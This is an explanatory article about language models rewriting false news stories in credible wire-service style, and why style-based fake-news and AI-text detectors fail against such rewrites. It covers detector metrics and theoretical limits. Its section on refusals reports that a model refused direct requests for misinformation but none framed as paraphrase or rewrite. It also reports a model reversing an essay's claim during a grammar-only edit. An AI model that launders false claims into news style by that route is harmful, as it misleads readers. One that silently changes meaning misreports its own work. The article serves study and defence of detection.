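# False news stories rewritten by language models to read like credible journalism, and why detectors struggle with them

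## Two questions about a news story: is it true, and who wrote it?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It is good at rewriting, and can change the tone, structure and vocabulary of a false news story until it reads like the work of a professional newsroom, while keeping the false claims. This causes trouble for readers, who judge a story partly by how it sounds, and for software that labels stories true or false from their wording.

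Two questions about such a story are easy to confuse. One concerns veracity, meaning whether the claims in the text are true. The other concerns authorship, meaning whether a person, a machine or both wrote it. Suppose that the council of an invented town, Millbrook, closes a footbridge because an inspector has found rust in one of its supports. Four articles about the bridge might then appear:

| | A person wrote it | A machine wrote it |
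| --- | --- | --- |
| True | A reporter sits through the council meeting and writes up the vote to close the bridge. | The local paper runs the council's minutes through a language model and prints the summary, which has the vote and the date right. |
| False | A resident with a grudge against the builder writes that the bridge collapsed and killed two people. | A website prints a language model's article about the same two deaths, with a calm statement from an engineer who does not exist. |

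Any answer to one question is compatible with any answer to the other. Software that detected machine-written text perfectly would flag both articles in the right-hand column, including the accurate summary, and would not flag the story the resident made up. Authorship can still be a useful hint in some places. If nearly everything a language model writes for a website turns out to be false, the next machine-written article there is probably false too, but somebody has to check a good number of the site's stories to know that.

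People have long written false news stories, including in mainstream outlets. In the early 2000s, Jayson Blair, a young reporter at *The New York Times*, published a series of fabricated articles there. *The Language of Fake News* (Grieve and Woodfield, 2023) examines his case.

Real stories also don't fit neatly into the table. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) analyzes 1,627 articles that five journalists at the news site BuzzFeed had checked claim by claim. The journalists soon stopped sorting stories into just true and false, because hardly any false story is false throughout and hardly any true one is free of errors. They instead rated each story as mostly true, a mixture of true and false, mostly false, or having no factual content. Authorship can be mixed too, as when a person drafts a story and a model polishes it, or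 the reverse.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive. Grieve and Woodfield liken the difference to that between "a falsehood and a lie". If the Millbrook resident knows that nobody died, the article is disinformation. A neighbour who believes it and passes it on is spreading misinformation but not disinformation, even though the text is identical.

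Some definitions of "misinformation" are narrower. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, uses the word in its *Recommendation of the Council on Information Integrity* (2025) only for content that people share unknowingly, so it never overlaps with "disinformation". The Council of Europe report *Information Disorder*, by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, makes a similar distinction based on intent to harm. The broader sense is common in computer science. For example, *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines misinformation "regardless of intent". This suits research on detection software, which analyses a text and usually has no information about the motives of the person who posted it. Wardle and Derakhshan avoid the phrase "fake news", which they consider too crude and too politicised. Computer scientists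 still use it, mostly when naming detection software.

### What news sounds like

Linguists use the word register for the kind of language that goes with a situation. News register is the wording, tone and structure typical of professional news reports. An accurate report on the Millbrook bridge might begin: "Millbrook council voted 7 to 2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane footbridge after an inspector found rust in a support, according to Anna Reyes, the town engineer." A resident might post something that is also true but doesn't sound like news: "Our bridge is RUSTING and they only shut it NOW!"

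That one sentence about the vote shows most of the conventions. It is a summary lead, which gives who, what, when, where and why. Later paragraphs would give details in decreasing order of importance, a structure journalists call the inverted pyramid. The sentence names its source and gives the source's job. It contains no opinion. If Reyes thinks the council acted too late, the reporter will quote her complaint and attribute it to her. News writing also has distinctive grammar. Grieve and Woodfield draw on the linguist Douglas Biber, who in 1988 measured 67 grammatical features across spoken and written British English. He found that newspaper prose used many nouns and words that modify nouns, while conversation used more verbs, pronouns and adverbs.

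These conventions reflect rules about conduct. Reuters, in *Standards & Values*, tells its journalists to keep unattributed opinion out of news stories. The Associated Press, in *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, requires attribution for any disputable fact that its own staff did not witness, gather or confirm. The Online News Association's ethics guide *Sources* calls attribution "the key way that journalists signal the reliability" of a report. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, the neutral voice spread because newspapers around the world followed *The New York Times* after its commercial success.

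Readers have had some reason to trust a story that sounds like credible journalism. The people who wrote that way mostly had training, an editor and a reputation to lose, and their prose came out of a process that included checking the facts. Readers also have few other ways to judge a story. Most cannot ring a source, such as a town engineer, to check it, and people are poor at spotting deception. *A Survey of Fake News* (Zhou and Zafarani, 2018) cites a mean accuracy of 54 per cent across more than 100 experiments, where guessing would give about 50.

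The inference was never fully reliable, though. The sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued in 1972 that objectivity can work as a "strategic ritual", in which quoting other people protects reporters when critics attack a story, because they can point to the procedure they followed. A genuine quotation proves only that somebody said something, not that it is true. According to the Associated Press guidance, a report full of verifiable facts from named, authoritative sources is "impossible to dispute". That may be so for readers who verify the facts, but others can't tell an invented engineer from a real one.

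### The Undeutsch hypothesis

Software developers had a theory to rely on as well as a habit. In 1967 the psychologist Udo Undeutsch proposed that a statement drawn from memory of a real experience differs in content and quality from an invented one. The Undeutsch hypothesis comes from forensic psychology, where the practical problem was whether to believe a witness. It led to checklists for assessing testimony, such as Criteria-Based Content Analysis, which assessors have used on child witnesses' accounts.

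Researchers then applied the idea to news. *Fake News Early Detection* (2019) cites the hypothesis as its reason for representing an article by its writing style. At the simplest level, its system uses word frequencies, adjusted for the length of the article. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2024) also starts from Undeutsch's hypothesis and contrasts the balanced tone of reputable outlets with the sensationalism of unreliable ones.

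That is quite a jump, because Undeutsch compared people who remember with people who invent, whereas Wu and colleagues compare kinds of publisher. Zhou and Zafarani caution that the theory concerns deceptive testimony, not fake news, and they list whether it applies to fake news as a question for future research. Few news writers also work from memory of their own experience.

The closest thing to a direct test in journalism is Grieve and Woodfield's analysis of Jayson Blair. It compares genuine and fabricated articles he wrote for the same newspaper in the same period, so differences between authors or newspapers can't explain the results. Blair's genuine articles were denser in information and showed more conviction. This fits Undeutsch's hypothesis well, but the analysis covers only one writer, who knew he was lying. Grieve and Woodfield see no clear reason to expect any difference in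 language when someone repeats a falsehood in good faith.

### Three kinds of tool

A fake-news detector labels a story true or false, usually from its text alone. Wu and colleagues define the task as using the articles in a collection that are already labeled real or fake to predict the labels of the rest. A program can score the wording of an article as soon as the article appears, before any fact-checker starts work. This speed matters because, as Potthast and colleagues point out, people share refutations much less than the stories they refute. In 2017 the same researchers saw another advantage, that writers "presumably have little control over their own writing style", but language models have since given writers a good deal of that control.

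An AI-text detector estimates whether a machine wrote a text, which has no direct bearing on whether the text is true. People may confuse detecting machine-written text with detecting false news partly because the two tasks have long been closely associated. In 2008, Badaskar and colleagues trained models to tell real news from articles generated by a language model of the time. Potthast and colleagues list that work as a precursor of fake-news detection, although it concerned authorship.

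Other methods look beyond the text. Some compare a story's claims with outside evidence, such as web documents or a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, places and things. One approach in Potthast and colleagues' survey scores a claim by how short the path is between its concepts in such a graph. This tests directly whether a claim is true, but the graph has to contain the relevant facts, and no database is likely to cover a footbridge in Millbrook. Web documents cover more subjects, but somebody has to decide which websites to believe. Other methods track how a story spreads and who passes it on. Zhou and Zafarani cite evidence that false news on Twitter travelled faster than true news and that more users retweeted it. These methods have nothing to measure until a story has spread. Zhou and Zafarani's survey also lists the source's record as a clue, but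 a new website has no record to check.

### How developers train and score a detector

A fake-news detector is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, and it is trained on articles that people have labelled. A program first turns each article into a list of numbers. Potthast and colleagues used counts of short runs of characters, common words and parts of speech, along with ten readability scores, the proportion of quoted words, the links to other sites and the average paragraph length. A training algorithm then searches for combinations of these numbers that separate the labelled groups. Potthast and colleagues used a random forest, which builds many small decision trees and takes the majority result. Each tree puts an article through a series of tests, such as whether its proportion of quoted words is above a certain threshold. For many newer detectors, developers instead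 take a language model that has already been trained on a large amount of text and train it further on the labelled articles, so that training also determines which signals count.

The developers must then test the classifier on articles it wasn't trained on, since it could score perfectly on the training articles by memorising them. Holding back random articles may not be enough, because the classifier could still do well by recognising a publisher's house style. To avoid this, when Potthast and colleagues trained classifiers to separate strongly partisan articles from mainstream ones, they tested each classifier on publishers that were missing from its training set.

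Several scores describe the result, and a small invented example is enough to define them. A detector processes 100 articles, of which 20 are false:

| | Detector flags it as false | Detector passes it as true | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False articles | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| True articles | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 15 of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of false articles that the detector catches: 15 of 20, or 75 per cent. The F1 score combines the two in one number from 0 to 100:

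F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 60 × 75 ÷ 135 ≈ 67

This kind of average stays near the lower of the two figures, so a detector cannot make up for very low precision with perfect recall. The false positive rate is the share of true articles that the detector wrongly flags, here 10 of 80, or 12.5 per cent. It is easy to confuse with precision, which depends on the share of alarms that are wrong, and the same ten mistakes make up 40 per cent of the alarms. The 40 per cent matters to an editor who has to work through the alarms, while the 12.5 per cent matters to a reporter worried about having an accurate story flagged.

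Accuracy, the share of all articles that the detector labels correctly, is 85 per cent here, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 80. The baseline for F1 is a program that flags every article in the table. It would have a precision of 20 per cent, a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 33.

That number depends on the mix of articles. Potthast and colleagues trained their fake-news classifiers on the partisan articles alone and counted both "mixture" and "mostly false" as fake, which made 39 per cent of the set fake. Flagging everything gives an F1 of 56 on that set. Their better style-based classifier had a precision of 43 per cent and a recall of 49 per cent, for an F1 of 46, and it wrongly flagged 41 per cent of the true stories. Much the same measurements of style did far better at separating partisan articles from mainstream ones, with an F1 of 78, compared with 66 for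 flagging everything.

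## How a language model changes the style of a story and keeps its claims

On request, a language model can change every feature that Potthast and colleagues measured, from the proportion of quoted words to the average paragraph length. In style rewriting, a model changes such features throughout a text but keeps its claims the same.

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

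A good deal of that text is news. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA, a family of models from 2023, got 82 per cent of its training data from two collections of web pages. News is common on the web, and it is the largest genre in all the South Slavic web collections in *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026). *Know thy corpus!* (2020) reports that OpenWebText, a public imitation of the training data for OpenAI's early model GPT-2, leans heavily towards current US news. A model trained on such text learns which words are likely to come next in a news report. After "The council voted 7 to 2 on", a day of the week is likely. After a disputable statement, "according to" is likely, followed by a name and a job title.

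Developers then train the model further on requests paired with good responses, so that a request for a neutral news report changes which words are likely to follow. Someone asking for a rewrite gives the model a story and a description of the style they want. The description favours certain words and a certain order of information, while the story makes its own names, numbers and events far more likely than any others, because a rewrite that moved the events from Millbrook to another town would be a bad response. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gives some idea of how closely models stick to content they receive. The researchers gave models summaries of human-written texts, and the models' versions scored at least 0.74 for similarity in meaning to the human texts, where identical texts would score 1.

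Nothing in this process compares the story with the world, so a false claim carries over as easily as a true one. *MANTIS* (2026), which presents a collection of rewritten news and a way to train detectors on it, states the condition for a faithful rewrite as an equation. If x is a story, T(x) its rewritten version and c(x) its core claim, then the rewrite preserves the claim when

c(T(x)) = c(x)

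If a rewrite keeps the claims of a false story, it is also false, and researchers can copy the label from the original without checking the facts again. Experiments that test detectors on rewritten stories depend on copying labels this way.

### A clock that runs backwards

Suppose that the town clock in Millbrook keeps perfect time, and somebody posts this:

> You won't BELIEVE what's happening in Millbrook!!! The town clock is running BACKWARDS! It started on Monday and nobody at the town hall is lifting a finger. Baker Tom Hale saw the whole thing and he's TERRIFIED. What are they hiding from us?

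A version in the style of a wire service, an agency such as Reuters that supplies reports to other news outlets, might read:

> Millbrook's town clock has been running backwards since Monday, according to Tom Hale, a baker. Town hall staff have taken no action so far, and Hale described the change as alarming.

| | Sensational version | Wire-service version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead | Teases the reader and holds the news back until the second sentence | Gives the event, the place, the day and the source at once |
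| Attribution | The baker turns up in the fourth sentence as a frightened witness | The baker's name and job support the first sentence |
| Sentiment | Capitals, exclamation marks, fear and suspicion | One mild word, "alarming" |
| Average sentence length | 8.6 words | 15.5 words |
| Central claim | The clock has run backwards since Monday | The clock has run backwards since Monday |

Only the bottom row is relevant to whether the clock story is true. The other rows describe the kinds of features that style-based detectors count and readers notice.

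The rewrite did alter some of the content around the central claim. It dropped the hint that the town hall is hiding something. In the post Hale was only terrified, but in the wire version he "described" the change, which implies that he made a statement to somebody. The second alteration is hard to avoid because news stories conventionally attribute information to sources, and each attribution is a claim about who said what.

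### How much of the story survives

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, had ChatGPT and six openly available models produce new versions of 587 false items that people had written about politics, celebrities and COVID-19. Some versions were paraphrases, some were rewrites in a more serious tone, and some were articles expanded from an item's opening sentences. To compare meanings, Chen and Shu converted the originals and ChatGPT's versions into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, then reduced the lists to two dimensions and plotted each text as a dot. Most of the dots for the new versions overlapped with those for the originals, but the most frequent words ranked differently. This suggests that the style changed while the meaning stayed broadly the same.

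The plot is fairly weak evidence about any single claim, though, because the two clouds of dots will overlap if the texts cover the same subjects. A report that the clock runs backwards would probably appear close to one denying it.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, compared machine-written and human-written texts using MAUVE, a score for two whole collections that doesn't match up individual items. The score falls when either collection contains kinds of text that the other lacks, and a score near 100 per cent means the two are almost indistinguishable. When simply asked for a fake news article, ChatGPT produced texts that scored 3.1 per cent against the political stories in the PolitiFact collection and 1.2 per cent against the celebrity stories in GossipCop. When a structured request tied each article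 to an existing false story, the scores rose to 72.5 and 71.8 per cent.

MAUVE here compares machine text with human-written fake news, not with real journalism, so these scores don't show that ChatGPT's articles resembled real news. Su and colleagues also measured dozens of features of style, complexity and tone, and on these ChatGPT's fake articles were further from real news than the human-written fakes. Part of the rise in MAUVE probably comes from subject matter, since a bare request leaves the topic open and a structured one fixes it. ChatGPT also wrote new articles based on a false story, which is a looser task than rewriting the story and keeping its claims.

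The same team's set of true news stories paraphrased by ChatGPT is a closer match to style rewriting. In samples of 100 pairs from each collection, similarity in meaning averaged 0.95 out of 1. Two team members rated how well each text fitted the standards of news writing, and gave the paraphrases 4.6 out of 5 and the originals 4.7. But the team had filtered the paraphrases by hand before rating them, and the originals were already written as news.

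Later studies had people check the claims directly. For *MANTIS*, two annotators compared 60 stories, half in English and half in Chinese, with versions by the newer models GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some versions made a story read more like mainstream news, and others made it more like a tabloid or changed its emotional tone or framing. The annotators judged that 58 of the 60 kept the factual claims and 57 had the intended presentation. Because the sample is small, the true share that keeps its claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 99 per cent.

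A language model can keep a story's main claim while cutting much of its detail. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to rewrite 50 true entertainment stories as hard news, the journalists' term for sober reporting on public affairs. The average length fell from 231 words to 139, and the rewrites kept only about 52 per cent of the named entities, such as people and places. Of the ten rewrites that Lai checked by hand, nine kept the key facts. If false stories lose names in the same way, fact-checkers will have fewer to follow up.

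Agreement drops further when the exact wording of a claim matters. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked four language researchers to judge whether 282 reworded claims from scientific papers were consistent with the originals. The judges considered 81.8 per cent consistent, and often disagreed about which ones were not.

Automatic checks can miss such changes. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, such as "some streams" to "all streams", and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, and 60 of 77 when another model had also reworded the surrounding sentences. It approved one passage even though its explanation mentioned the change from "often" to "always". A short checklist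 covering points such as negation, frequency and certainty cut its errors to 1 in 78. A review of 24 of the rewrites found a possible further shift in meaning, beyond the planted one, in 20.

The *MANTIS* annotators found that 58 of 60 rewrites kept their claims, while Kaliutau's review found that 20 of 24 may have shifted in meaning. The gap probably comes mostly from how strict each question was, since the annotators looked for the factual claims and the review counted any possible shift. The looser standard seems good enough for a story like the one about the clock, which isn't running backwards whether or not the story includes "reportedly". A small change can more easily make a true story false. If an inspector says that rust may have weakened a footbridge and the rewrite drops the "may", the new version could be false but still be labeled true in a collection.

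### Why refusals catch little of this

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests. Chen and Shu tested this on ChatGPT in 2023, making each kind of request 100 times. ChatGPT refused 91 to 95 per cent of open requests to make up misinformation, but none of the requests to paraphrase, rewrite or expand a text they supplied.

A request to rewrite a false story need not mention that the story is false, so it can look exactly like a press officer's request to polish a clumsy but accurate statement. To refuse one and help with the other, the model would have to establish that the first text is false, which is the problem fact-checkers already have. Nothing in its training data could settle a claim about what happened in Millbrook on Monday. Refusing every request of this kind would stop people from using the model as an editor, which is one of its main uses.

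Chen and Shu therefore expect that filters that look for bad intent in a request will do little against rewriting, and call for methods that check facts while the model is producing its answer. Their refusal figures come from one old model, but the request is ambiguous whichever model receives it. In their 2026 survey of the field, Wei and colleagues still count rewriting that changes the surface of a deceptive claim but keeps the claim among the main threats to content.

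### Where the imitation falls short

Models are better at imitating a genre than a person. Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions that six models from 2023 had written from the headline and the first three words. They used a detailed computer grammar of English to classify the words and constructions. The journalists used roughly twice as many different words as any one model. The models closely resembled one another, but the journalists differed more from each other than from a model, as if the models wrote in an "averaged" version of everyone's grammar. *Catch Me If You Can?* also found that models still struggle to reproduce the implicit style of individual everyday authors.

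If a false story lacks a reporter's individual style, that is a small handicap for someone passing it off as news. Wire-service prose follows shared conventions, and editors remove most of a reporter's personal habits from it, so few readers would notice that the style is missing.

Wu, Ho and colleagues describe frequent use of characteristic vocabulary as the main stylistic trait of machine-rewritten text. They cite earlier work on the overuse of words such as "crucial" and "delve" in medical abstracts. Such words are a clue that a model wrote the text, but they don't show whether its claims are true.

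Invented details are a different kind of flaw because they add false claims. Chen and Shu note that a model asked for news without any facts to work from tends to make up dates, names, addresses, numbers and quotes. A rewriting request supplies facts, but perhaps not all the ones that news style calls for. If the post about the clock had named no witness, a wire-service version would still need a source, and the model would very likely add one such as "a town hall spokesperson". The story would then contain a second falsehood, which a reporter could expose with one call to the town hall.

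It is hard to say exactly how much of this changed in 2025 and 2026, because the studies of older and newer models used different texts and checks. The newer models can follow fairly narrow instructions. In the *MANTIS* experiments, the researchers asked for a change in just one thing at a time (writing style, emotional tone, or framing), and the annotators nearly always saw the intended change.

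Newer models also still make changes that nobody asked for. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic edit 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models moved the essays' meaning in a common direction, and further than the students' own revisions had. One student had argued that the benefits of the cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Anthropic's Claude Haiku, asked to fix the grammar, reversed the claim, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". Across the essays, the models' edits also roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, which wire services try to avoid. These were opinion essays, however, and a news report probably gives a model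 more fixed facts to copy. Larger models may also preserve meaning better than the small ones tested.

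## What a detector can and cannot infer from text alone

A faithful rewrite changes a story's style but not its claims. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, separates the two by writing a news document as a pair, d = (s, c), where s is the publisher's style and c is the content that makes the story true or false. A classifier trained on labelled articles will rely on whichever part predicts the labels more easily, often s. There is an exact limit on how well any detector can do with s alone.

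### The ceiling on style

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of true and false stories, and a detector receives only the style of each one. Let P_T(s) be the share of true stories written in style s, and P_F(s) the share of false stories written in it. Even if the developers knew all these shares exactly, they could do no better than label each style with whichever group uses it more. The detector would then be right about the larger group and wrong about the smaller one, so its accuracy over all styles would be

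best accuracy = ½ × Σ max(P_T(s), P_F(s))

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_T(s) − P_F(s)|

The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each set of shares adds up to 1. Putting these facts together gives

best accuracy = ½ + TV/2

In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) derives the same limit for telling human text from machine text and calls it standard in statistical decision theory. The limit holds for any two groups of texts, including true and false news.

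Take an invented case in which tone is the only feature of style:

| | True stories | False stories | False stories after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm tone | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| Sensational tone | 20% | 70% | 20% |

Before rewriting, the gap is 50 points in each row, so TV is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and the ceiling on accuracy is 75 per cent. A detector reaches that ceiling by flagging every sensational story. Out of 100 true and 100 false stories, it passes 80 true ones and catches 70 false ones, so it gets 150 of 200 right. After rewriting, the first and third columns are identical, so TV is 0 and the ceiling is 50 per cent, the same as random guessing.

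The ceiling falls in proportion to the amount of rewriting. If language models rewrite only half of the false stories, 55 per cent of all false stories will be calm, which makes TV 0.25 and the ceiling 62.5 per cent. A detector can also do worse than chance. If the rewriting goes too far and makes 95 per cent of the false stories calm, the best rule is to flag calm stories, which gets 57.5 per cent right. A detector still using the old rule gets only 42.5 per cent right.

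Real detectors measure far more than tone, and extra measurements can only raise the ceiling on accuracy or leave it unchanged. A rewrite therefore has to match true news on every measured feature to bring the ceiling down to exactly 50 per cent. It probably won't, if only because machine-written text has patterns of its own. But those patterns help a fake-news detector only as long as true stories lack them, and honest newsrooms use language models too.

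Estimates of TV also depend on which stories the developers use. Verma studied a popular collection whose true articles all came from Reuters, while the false ones came from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. The two groups differ hugely in style, but much of the difference reflects who published them. A classifier that received only each article's topic label scored a perfect F1 of 100, and classifiers trained on the articles themselves scored above 98. When Verma ran the article-trained classifiers on a separate collection of short political claims, they rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one 54 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

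### Why the claims don't rescue the detector

A detector that reads the whole text receives the content c as well as the style s. The formula still applies, with whole texts in place of styles. The ceiling is at least as high, and for some stories it is much higher. A story about a town clock that runs backwards is suspicious however it is written, and a program can recognise a hoax that fact-checkers exposed years ago. A story may also contradict itself or something the model learned in training.

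A claim that is both plausible and new is harder to judge. Suppose someone publishes a soberly written report that Millbrook council voted on Tuesday to close a footbridge. A vote to close it and a vote to keep it open would be equally ordinary. The text could be identical whether or not the council voted that way, so a program that receives only the text must give it the same label in both cases, and one of those labels will be wrong. A larger model or a better training set won't fix this, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

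The content of a new claim can still carry some signal. False claims may be more dramatic than true ones on average, or fit less well with how the world usually works. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested this on events that happened after the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini ended. They asked the model to rate how believable it found 240 false claims generated by a related model and 40 true ones compiled from news outlets and official sources. The chance that it rated a random true claim above a random false one was 68 per cent. With a briefing on common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear, this chance rose to about 82 per cent.

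That is much better than guessing, but a detector will probably do worse on rewritten news. When GPT-4o-mini reported having no reliable factual basis for judging a claim, it rated true claims only 0.28 points higher than false ones on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.27 points when it reported some general knowledge of the topic. Some of the signal may also have been in the wording, because the true and false claims came from different kinds of author. The briefing teaches a model to detect persuasion, but a rewrite in wire-service style removes much of the open emotion. The rewrite would keep, or even add, an appeal to authority such as an invented engineer.

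Newer models also struggle with recent facts when they rely only on their training. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, on 103 open questions about facts that had changed after the models' training ended. Without web search, it answered 24 correctly. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test built from fresh news, turning off web search cut models' accuracy by between 17 and 74.5 percentage points. Both papers tested question answering rather than the detection of false stories, but a false story about very recent events poses much the same problem.

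People also benefit from looking things up. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster et al., 2020) reports a test in which two volunteers judged about 100 statements that a language model had added to news articles. The volunteer who saw only the text reached an F1 of 68, and the one who could use outside sources reached 84. This is thin evidence, with one person in each condition, but the difference is in the expected direction.

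A detector that looks things up is no longer judging from text alone. Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) warn in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* that systems that ignore the state of the world miss well-presented misinformation. Many systems that do use evidence don't assess whether it is reliable, so the survey often prefers the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

### Two theorems about authorship

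The same mathematics applies to detecting whether a machine wrote the text. Here the two distributions are human writing and machine writing, and researchers have debated since 2023 how different they will remain.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, put an upper limit on detection. TV is also the largest gap that any flagging rule can open up between two groups. If a rule flags a certain share of human texts, the share of machine texts it flags can be at most TV higher:

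recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

Developers can usually make a detector stricter or looser, which changes both rates together. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every setting gives a curve, and the area under it, called the AUROC, sums up the detector's performance in one number. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Taking the highest recall that the inequality allows at each false positive rate, and adding up the area, gives the theorem:

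AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.875. If it is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.68. A detector that catches more than 90 per cent of machine texts while flagging under 1 per cent of human ones is possible only if the TV is above 0.89.

The theorem is sound, but the gloomy conclusion also depends on the assumption that TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence for this. In a toy language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also estimated TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, sorting all the tokens into just five groups to make the estimate possible, and found that it fell as the model grew. Neither setting closely resembles a modern chatbot. Chatbots, unlike GPT-2, are further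 trained on good responses, which may well move their writing away from the ordinary human range.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, but reply that it concerns a single sample and that small differences add up over many. If the total variation distance (TV) for one sample is δ, the number of independent samples needed to reach a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving δ requires about four times as many samples. As long as δ is above zero, enough samples will bring the AUROC arbitrarily close to 1.

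Suppose some turn of phrase appears in 55 per cent of a machine's sentences and 45 per cent of a person's. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.1, and the best guess from one sentence is right 55 per cent of the time. Given 100 independent sentences, guessing "machine" if the phrase appears in more than half of them is right about 84 per cent of the time, and with 400 sentences it is right about 98 per cent of the time.

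Sentences in one article aren't independent, because they share a subject and an author. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case, which shows that a detector needs more samples when the samples are more dependent on each other. They also assume that all the samples come from the same source. That is reasonable for their example of a social media account with many posts, and for pooling articles from a suspicious network of websites, but a reader checking one short story doesn't have 400 more sentences of it to test.

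Schnell considers the two results compatible because one describes what happens as the distributions move closer together and the other describes how much can be learned from the remaining gap. Both treat human writing as a single known distribution. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that people write differently and that some may write much like a machine. If the TV between machine text and the writing of a tenth of humans is only 0.05, a detector that catches 80 per cent of machine texts must wrongly flag at least 7.5 per cent of human texts on average. Garland was writing about students, but reporters who follow a strict house style might be another such group.

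Even after three years of better models, the bound doesn't seem to limit the detection of text that is entirely machine-written. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran detectors on about 36,000 documents from 24 test collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of fully machine-written texts, while wrongly flagging about 0.01 per cent of English human texts. By the inequality above, TV for texts like these must be at least about 0.97, which puts the upper limit on AUROC at 0.9995 or more, even when the detector sees only one document at a time.

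Detectors are less accurate on texts in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, including rewritten false stories. The leading detectors identified about 77 to 81 per cent of these texts as machine prose. Part of the shortfall arises because the test collections count even very lightly edited text as machine prose, and a full rewrite should be easier to spot. Even 77 per cent is far better than guessing.

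The total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing can be high even when the TV between true and false stories is near zero. If one model polishes both true and false stories, they will all carry the same traces, which will identify the model but not the false stories. For this reason, Schuster and colleagues argue that an AI-text detector can work well against impersonation but fail to tell honest uses of a model from dishonest ones.

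### Rare falsehoods and frequent false alarms

The discussion of accuracy so far has assumed equal numbers of true and false stories, but false stories are much rarer in most places where someone might run a detector. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 articles, of which 1,000 are false, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true ones. It would flag 900 false articles and 49,950 true ones, so only about 1.8 per cent of the flagged articles would be false (the detector's precision).

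The false positive rate has to be tiny before most alarms are right:

| False positive rate | False stories flagged | True stories flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If one article in 1,000 is false, the odds that a given article is false are 1 to 999 before the detector runs. An alarm multiplies those odds by the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate. With 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate, the multiplier is 18 and the odds become 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. If the false positive rate is 0.01 per cent, the multiplier is 9,000 and the odds are about 9 to 1 that the article is false.

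The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how common something is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces it to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. Test collections make the mistake easy because they often contain about as many false stories as true ones. On 1,000 of each, the detector with the 5 per cent rate would raise 900 right alarms and 50 wrong ones, giving it a precision of 95 per cent and an F1 of about 92. A developer could report those figures honestly and still release a detector whose alarms are wrong 98 times out of 100.

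Detectors can realistically achieve very low false positive rates for authorship. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. A detector that judges veracity from style can match this only if the style of true and false stories differs enough. To catch 90 per cent of false stories while flagging 0.01 per cent of true ones, it needs a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.9 between the two groups. In the invented example about tone, TV was 0.5 before any rewriting, and flagging every sensational story on the platform would catch 700 false stories and 199,800 true ones.

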